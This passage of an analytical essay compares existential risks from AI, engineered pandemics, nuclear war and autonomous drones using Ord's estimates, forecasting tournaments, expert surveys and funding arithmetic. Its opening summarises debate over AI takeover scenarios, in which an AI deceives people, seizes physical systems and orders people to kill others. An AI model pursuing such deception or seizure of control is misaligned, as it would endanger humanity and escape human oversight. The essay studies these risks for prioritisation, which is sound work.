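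For any of these plans to succeed, an AI system would need to aim to cause human extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and then keep running without people. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the study starts in the wrong place. An AI system that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or to make weapons for a false reason. It could also take as long as it needed, provided it stayed in power. This is a good answer to the claim that killing the last survivors would be too difficult, but it assumes that the system has already taken control. The disagreement is mostly about how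 hard that would be.

The requirement that AI aim at extinction is also open to doubt. People have driven many species to extinction by taking over their land, and AI could do the same to people in Bostrom's example of a planet covered in mines and power plants. RAND's study also leaves out takeovers that would be existential catastrophes without killing everyone.

### With or without a successor

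If a pandemic killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth should remain habitable. After an AI takeover, the AI would already be humanity's successor. It could prevent any other civilisation from arising and might spread to other planets.

Whether an AI takeover would be better or worse than a pandemic depends on the AI civilisation that followed. If AI systems could have good lives, their civilisation might be worth something even though humans had lost control. If they had no experiences, it might be worth nothing, and if they created suffering on a large scale, it could be worse than an empty planet. Nobody knows which of these outcomes to expect.

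The ranking can depend on how valuable a future under AI control would be. If such a future would have a fraction s of the value of a human one, pandemics overtake AI in the first row of the table when s is more than two-thirds. Few people who fear misalignment would expect a future that good from a system whose goals no one had chosen, but someone who thinks most minds would come to hold good values might.

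### Will there be a singularity?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad challenges the first step of the argument, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. He argues that new ideas generally become harder to find. For example, it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than computing power, and chips cannot shrink forever.

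He adds that the part of a complicated process that is hardest to speed up usually limits its growth. If AI made nine-tenths of AI research instantaneous but could not accelerate the rest, research would become only ten times faster, however clever the AI was. Training runs take time and researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas, so this is a serious objection to the idea that an intelligence explosion would continue for many generations of AI.

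People who expect a singularity can reply that they have allowed for diminishing returns. In Todd's scenario, the research workforce grows more than a hundredfold in a few years, whereas the 18-fold increase in chip research took decades. The limits might also take effect too late to keep people safe. A tenfold acceleration for a few years would fall short of a singularity, but it could still produce systems that people were unable to control. Qureshi notes that AI could pose existential threats even without an explosion, for example by helping people design new biological weapons.

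Todd reports that experts give a 40–60% chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct, and a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people within two years of reaching AGI. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but they show that people can take the argument seriously without thinking a sudden explosion likely.

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did a few years ago. According to Todd, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020. A 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave a median date 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. Qureshi thinks AGI within the next decade is "surprisingly plausible", though far from guaranteed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported in 2025 that many researchers did not expect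 the dominant approach to lead to AGI. It also described progress as slowing, but models released since then have contradicted this. Because forecasts have shifted by decades within a few years, they are a poor basis for precise plans.

If superintelligence arrived in 50 years instead of ten, half of an evenly spread pandemic risk would come before it, and the ratio in the table would be between six and seven. Doubts about whether a singularity will happen at all also lower the estimate of AI risk, but with the pandemic risk held at 1 in 30, AI stays first until its risk falls below 1 in 30. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 already allows for the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive this century, so a sceptic would have to think it at least three times too high to reverse the order.

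### Would AI end the other risks?

The ratio of 33 is also based on the assumption that aligned AI would make humanity safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom says superintelligence might prevent disasters from synthetic biology, nuclear war and other technologies. Whether it did could depend on how many powers had it. A single world authority, or several that cooperated closely, could stop people from making the most dangerous weapons. With many independent powers, someone might eventually use a weapon that nobody could defend against. Bostrom gives engineered organisms and advanced drones as possible examples.

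An aligned AI system does what its developers or users intend, and some users intend harm. Two hostile governments with perfectly obedient AI systems could still fight a war. A world authority strong enough to prevent every attack could become a permanent tyranny.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that AI ends the other risks after ten years. Half of the later pandemic risk then still matters, and the ratio falls from 33 to about 6. AI remains ahead, but a donor who found pandemics ten times as tractable would fund pandemic prevention instead.

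The years before any protection arrived could be especially dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of discoveries happens in a decade. The past century's inventions included penicillin, but also biological weapons, drones and the atomic bomb. Governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new weapon. They might also attack one another over AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world with AI. They hope the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, as the threat of nuclear retaliation has, but a country might mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

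### Beyond survival

Every calculation above counts only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, William MacAskill argues that this leaves out most of what is at stake. He multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be, on average, only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The risk of not surviving lowers the expected value of the future by 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Falling short of the best feasible future after surviving lowers it by 72% of that value (80% × 90%), 36 times as much.

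If the chance of survival is 87%, as in the ranking above, and the average quality of the future is again 10% of the best possible, halving the AI risk adds 0.48% of the best possible value and halving the pandemic risk adds 0.15%. Raising the average quality from 10% to 11% adds 0.87%, more than the other two combined. MacAskill's view therefore weakens the case for putting survival first, but not necessarily the case for prioritising AI. Decisions during the transition, such as who commands the most powerful systems and what rights digital minds have, could affect the quality of the future for a very long time, while preventing a pandemic would mostly affect whether there is a future at all.

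But the 10% is a guess, and the calculation favours work on better futures only if the future is likely to fall far short of its potential. If a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 90% of the best feasible value, raising that by one percentage point would still add only 0.87%, while halving the AI risk would add 4.35%. Improving the distant future may also be harder than preventing a catastrophe, since later generations could undo today's decisions. MacAskill replies that AI might make some early decisions permanent. A constitution that AI systems enforced forever could protect people's freedom or make a tyranny impossible to overthrow, and people today may disagree about which it would do.

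## How do forecasters and funders rank these risks?

Ord's best guess, given in a table in *The Precipice*, was that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years of 2020 and engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
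| *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| *All human-caused risks* | *1 in 6* |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* |

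Ord warned that each number "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts AI between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and engineered pandemics between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. The two ranges overlap, so pandemics could rank first within his margin of error. Nuclear war would still rank below both, because three times his estimate is only about 1 in 330.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) wrote that even a factor-of-three margin of error seemed too narrow, and that the estimates might be off by a factor of 10 or 50. A reader replied that rounding to the nearest power of ten allows an error of roughly a factor of three. That may explain where the margin came from, but it doesn't justify trusting the estimates to the nearest power of ten.

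In February 2024 Ord reviewed four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in 2026. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. Biologists had better tools for detecting new diseases, for example, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of the changes was large enough to alter them.

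### Where would drones go?

A drone catastrophe could count as nuclear war or unaligned AI in Ord's table. A dictatorship that used drones to rule forever would probably go under "other human-caused risks". According to Aird, that row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and extreme scientific experiments.

Suppose dystopias make up half of the "other" row, and drones would be decisive in a tenth of the dystopias and a tenth of the nuclear catastrophes. Ord gives none of these fractions. Drones would then contribute a risk of 1 in 1,000 through tyranny and 1 in 10,000 through nuclear war. The risk through tyranny alone would be as large as Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war, because Ord thinks humanity would very probably recover from a nuclear war, whereas a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by definition. A reader who doubts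 that any tyranny could be permanent would get a much smaller number.

Turchin's guess of 1% for extinction by drones would put drones fifth in the table, above nuclear war and climate change, but it is too rough to compare directly with Ord's estimates.

Aird could not tell whether "unaligned AI" includes a system that obeys a malicious owner. Ord's chapter mostly describes AI seizing control, but it also mentions deliberate misuse as a threat. If his 1 in 10 estimate excludes misuse, the table understates the total risk from AI, and the AI row may not cover a coup carried out with obedient drones.

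Misuse and war may be a large part of AI risk. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. Two of the five main scenarios were a war made possible by AI and deliberate misuse outside such a war. In the other three, AI systems pursued the wrong goals or gained too much influence. The 75 respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own answers. The war scenario could include a drone war, but also a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

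### The forecasting tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected judgements from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions settled within a year or two, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects.

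From June to October the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not yet be checked, so the institute scored long-run questions by "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters who correctly predict the other participants' forecasts.

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years (about 800 million people today), and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The last column gives specialists' forecasts of the risk from their own field, except in the bottom row, which covers all the experts.

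| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.01%, including natural pathogens |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts were gloomier about catastrophes too, with medians of 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. So people can agree that nuclear war is the more likely disaster and still rank AI first as an existential risk.

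The superforecasters and Ord disagree about which risk ranks second. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His broader definition, which includes permanent collapse and tyranny, doesn't obviously explain the difference, since a nuclear war could also lead to either.

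The specialists' medians support Ord's order, with 1.01% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But only seven biology specialists answered the final survey, and the two medians come from different people judging different risks. (Williams writes that every group of experts put biological risk last, which does not fit these medians.) The institute also kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the team discussions because it feared participants would write down dangerous ideas. The biological forecasts therefore received less criticism from other participants than the AI forecasts did.

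### Experts or superforecasters?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither of the tournament's two groups materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' views closer.

The experts may have overestimated the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually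 open to strange ideas. People who were good at predicting other participants' answers also tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the five AI experts who did best at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by AI, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts.

But reciprocal scoring may favour the superforecasters unfairly. They did better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, which is weak evidence that they can predict what AI will do. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

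The superforecasters' clearest failure so far has been in predicting AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the results that AI systems achieved an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, at 2.3%.

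The institute found no significant relationship between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so it does not follow that they also underestimated the danger. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical person in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress also explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, and the AI experts' to 6%. The groups still differed sixfold under the same assumption, so they must disagree about what AGI would do. The institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their old estimates, according to Astral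 Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

The estimates may depend heavily on how the question is worded. Readers of the institute's announcement noticed that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but a reader objected that this didn't establish how much less. An effect that large makes it unwise to read much into the difference between 0.01% and 0.074%.

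### A million deaths instead of 800 million

The tournament had no separate forecast for drones, but they would have ranked low. At Aguirre's rate of one death for every two drones, killing 800 million people would take 1.6 billion drones, more than 130 years of combined Ukrainian and Russian output. Killing a million people would take two months of that output, so a ranking with a lower death threshold should place drones much higher.

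For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy.

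AI with dangerous capabilities came out at 21.5% and "weapons and cyberattacks" at 21.0%, but their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so neither is clearly first. Power centralisation followed at 18.0%, and misalignment, which longtermists usually rank first, was at about 17%. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, though only 26.8% picked it.

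The 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 includes outcomes other than AI weapons killing a million people, such as a computer virus that costs companies $100 billion. The category puts autonomous weapons together with malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% comes from drones. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming reasonable precautions. That may be their considered view, but people who answer in percentages may also avoid very small numbers.

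The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%, and its superforecasters at 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues give their lower threshold as one reason their results differ from the tournament's. Two people who agree on the facts could reasonably rank weapons near the top if they want to prevent the next disaster with a million deaths, or near the bottom if they want to prevent extinction.

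For nearly all the risks, the experts gave much of the responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI. Those companies' danger thresholds have concentrated on threats other than autonomous weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but none for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels concern chemical and biological weapons. This focus makes some sense, because would-be bioterrorists often lack knowledge, whereas the main obstacle to a huge drone attack is getting enough drones. Leaving out autonomous weapons would be harder to defend if an army used one of these models to choose targets.

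### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours has put AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list since 2016. Its order has changed since then, mostly because it now thinks AGI could arrive within a decade. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, as it explains in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). A copy of 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* from March 2026 begins with these three:

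1. AI systems that gain power while pursuing the wrong goals
2. people who use AI to seize or keep power
3. catastrophic pandemics, including ones that AI makes easier to cause

Several newer AI problems come next, including the moral status of digital minds and the use of AI to create catastrophic new weapons. War between great powers follows, then factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, preventable disease in poor countries and climate change.

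Drones have no entry of their own, but someone who wanted to work on them could justify it under power grabs, great-power war or the misuse of AI to make weapons, since drones could play a part in any of these. AI misuse and pandemics have separate entries, although an engineered pathogen is the most familiar example of a catastrophic weapon that AI might help someone make.

The 80,000 Hours list depends less on concern for future people than its emphasis on extinction suggests. The organisation says that if it ignored future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would "plausibly still be our top issues", because they threaten people alive today. If it also gave up its expectations about AI, its focus on catastrophes and its willingness to bet on uncertain projects, global health might come first. Rejecting longtermism is therefore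 not enough reason to change the top of the list. Doubts about how soon AI will transform the world could do more to change it.

Since April 2025 the organisation has concentrated on AGI, and it warns that its views on unrelated problems may go out of date. It also takes advice from Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, so when the two agree about what matters most, they are probably relying on some of the same judgements.

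### Where the money goes

80,000 Hours estimates that $1–2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics, and 500 times as much on climate change. For AI it estimates the number of people working to reduce the risks, which it puts at fewer than 10,000. If each of them cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), spending on AI risks would be less than $2 billion, and AI would look about as neglected as engineered pandemics. If only the thousand or so who work on alignment and control were counted, spending would be about $200 million, and AI would look several times more neglected.

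Much less work seems to be done on the dangers of military AI, and Founders Pledge judged the area neglected. Governments spend heavily on military AI, but money for building drones does not fund research on how drones might start a nuclear war.

Nuclear risk shows that funding does not always increase when a risk does. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, but it left the field. Ord says that experts then had to look for other careers just as the risk was rising. This is partly an opportunity for a new donor, because some of the projects that lost funding were presumably good.

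Participants in the forecasting tournament made a similar distinction between the size of a risk and the need for more money. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons in their final answers. They seem to have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI funding was further below the right level.

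### Counting one pandemic twice

Suppose there is a 3% chance of an AI takeover this century, a 2% chance of an existential pandemic made without AI, and a 1% chance of one made with AI. Suppose also that at most one of these can happen. The total risk is then 6%.

An AI researcher could count the AI-assisted pandemic as an AI risk, which brings the total for AI to 4%. A biologist could count it as a pandemic risk, which brings the total for pandemics to 3%. Adding their figures gives 7%, which counts the AI-assisted pandemic twice. If a third person counts it again as a separate 1% risk from misuse of AI, the total rises to 8%, a third higher than the correct 6%.

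The ranking also depends on how the risks are categorised. If the AI-assisted pandemic is counted only under AI, the risk is 4% for AI and 2% for pandemics. If it is counted only under pandemics, both are 3%. A writer can therefore make AI rank first or tie with pandemics without changing any estimate.

Saeri and colleagues faced this problem with their own categories. They note that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding up the probabilities for their five most severe risks would give a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030. They warn against this inference because they did not ask for a combined probability and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

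Overlapping figures are still useful to a funder who does not add them up. In the invented example, perfectly safe AI would remove 4 percentage points of risk and a perfect defence against pandemics would remove 3. Each figure is correct for one solution on its own. But a funder who paid for both would remove 6 points rather than 7, because either solution would prevent the AI-assisted pandemic, which accounts for 1 point in both figures.

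Drones need the same care, because if a coup with autonomous weapons already counts as an AI-enabled power grab, a separate row for drones would count it again. It might still be useful to estimate how many coups, wars and takeovers would fail without drones, since those are the ones a campaign to restrict drones could prevent.

### Why fund more than the top risk?

If AI is the largest risk, it might seem that every dollar should go to AI. But the best projects in a field usually get money first, so each further dollar tends to achieve less. Imagine that the first $100 million spent on a risk removes a tenth of it, and that each further $100 million removes half as much as the one before. Using Ord's estimates for the size of each risk, the reductions in percentage points would be:

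| Risk | First $100 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (1 in 10) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Engineered pandemics (1 in 30) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If we use invented rates of risk reduction as an example, a funder with $200 million should spend it all on AI. A funder with $400 million should spend $300 million on AI and $100 million on pandemics, which removes 2.08 points of risk, compared with 1.88 if everything goes to AI. The best split also depends on what others have already spent. If they had given pandemics $100 million and AI nothing, the new funder's first $300 million should go to AI.

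Drones could enter this portfolio even if the risk from them is small, because a cheap project on a small risk can be a better use of money than the latest of many projects on a large one. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, as in the tyranny example, and removing a tenth of it also cost $100 million, a funder would have $1.3 billion of better uses for the money first. But a campaign or a set of safeguards against coups might cost much less. If $10 million were enough, drones would come after the first $600 million.

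Uncertainty about the risks is a weaker reason to spread money across them than people often assume, because a funder who wants to remove as much expected risk as possible can average the competing estimates. Ord's figures and the superforecasters' figures for extinction both put AI first. Averaging the two with equal weight puts engineered pandemics second at 1.67%, ahead of nuclear war at 0.09%. Nuclear war would move ahead only if the funder were more than 98% sure that the superforecasters were right. But Ord's higher pandemic estimate dominates the average, so a funder who thinks his method tends to produce numbers that are too high should not use a simple average.

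Uncertainty matters more when money can reduce it. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason for people to explore different problems, since others can follow if one person finds a promising one. Suppose a small research grant showed that the risk from drones was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The $10 million project would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as much per dollar as the first $100 million spent on AI. The grant would be worth making even if this result was unlikely, provided that funders were willing to act on it.

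This applies mainly to large funders and movements. Someone with $10,000 to give has little reason to divide it among five risks, because the gift is too small to use up the good opportunities in any of them. Careers are even harder to divide. 80,000 Hours aims to steer most readers towards its top problems, but it does not want all of them to work on the first one or two. It thinks a person may have a hundred times more impact in a job that suits them much better, far more than the threefold difference between Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. An engineer who understands drones, or a diplomat who knows the people negotiating over them, might therefore do more good working on drones than as a mediocre AI researcher.
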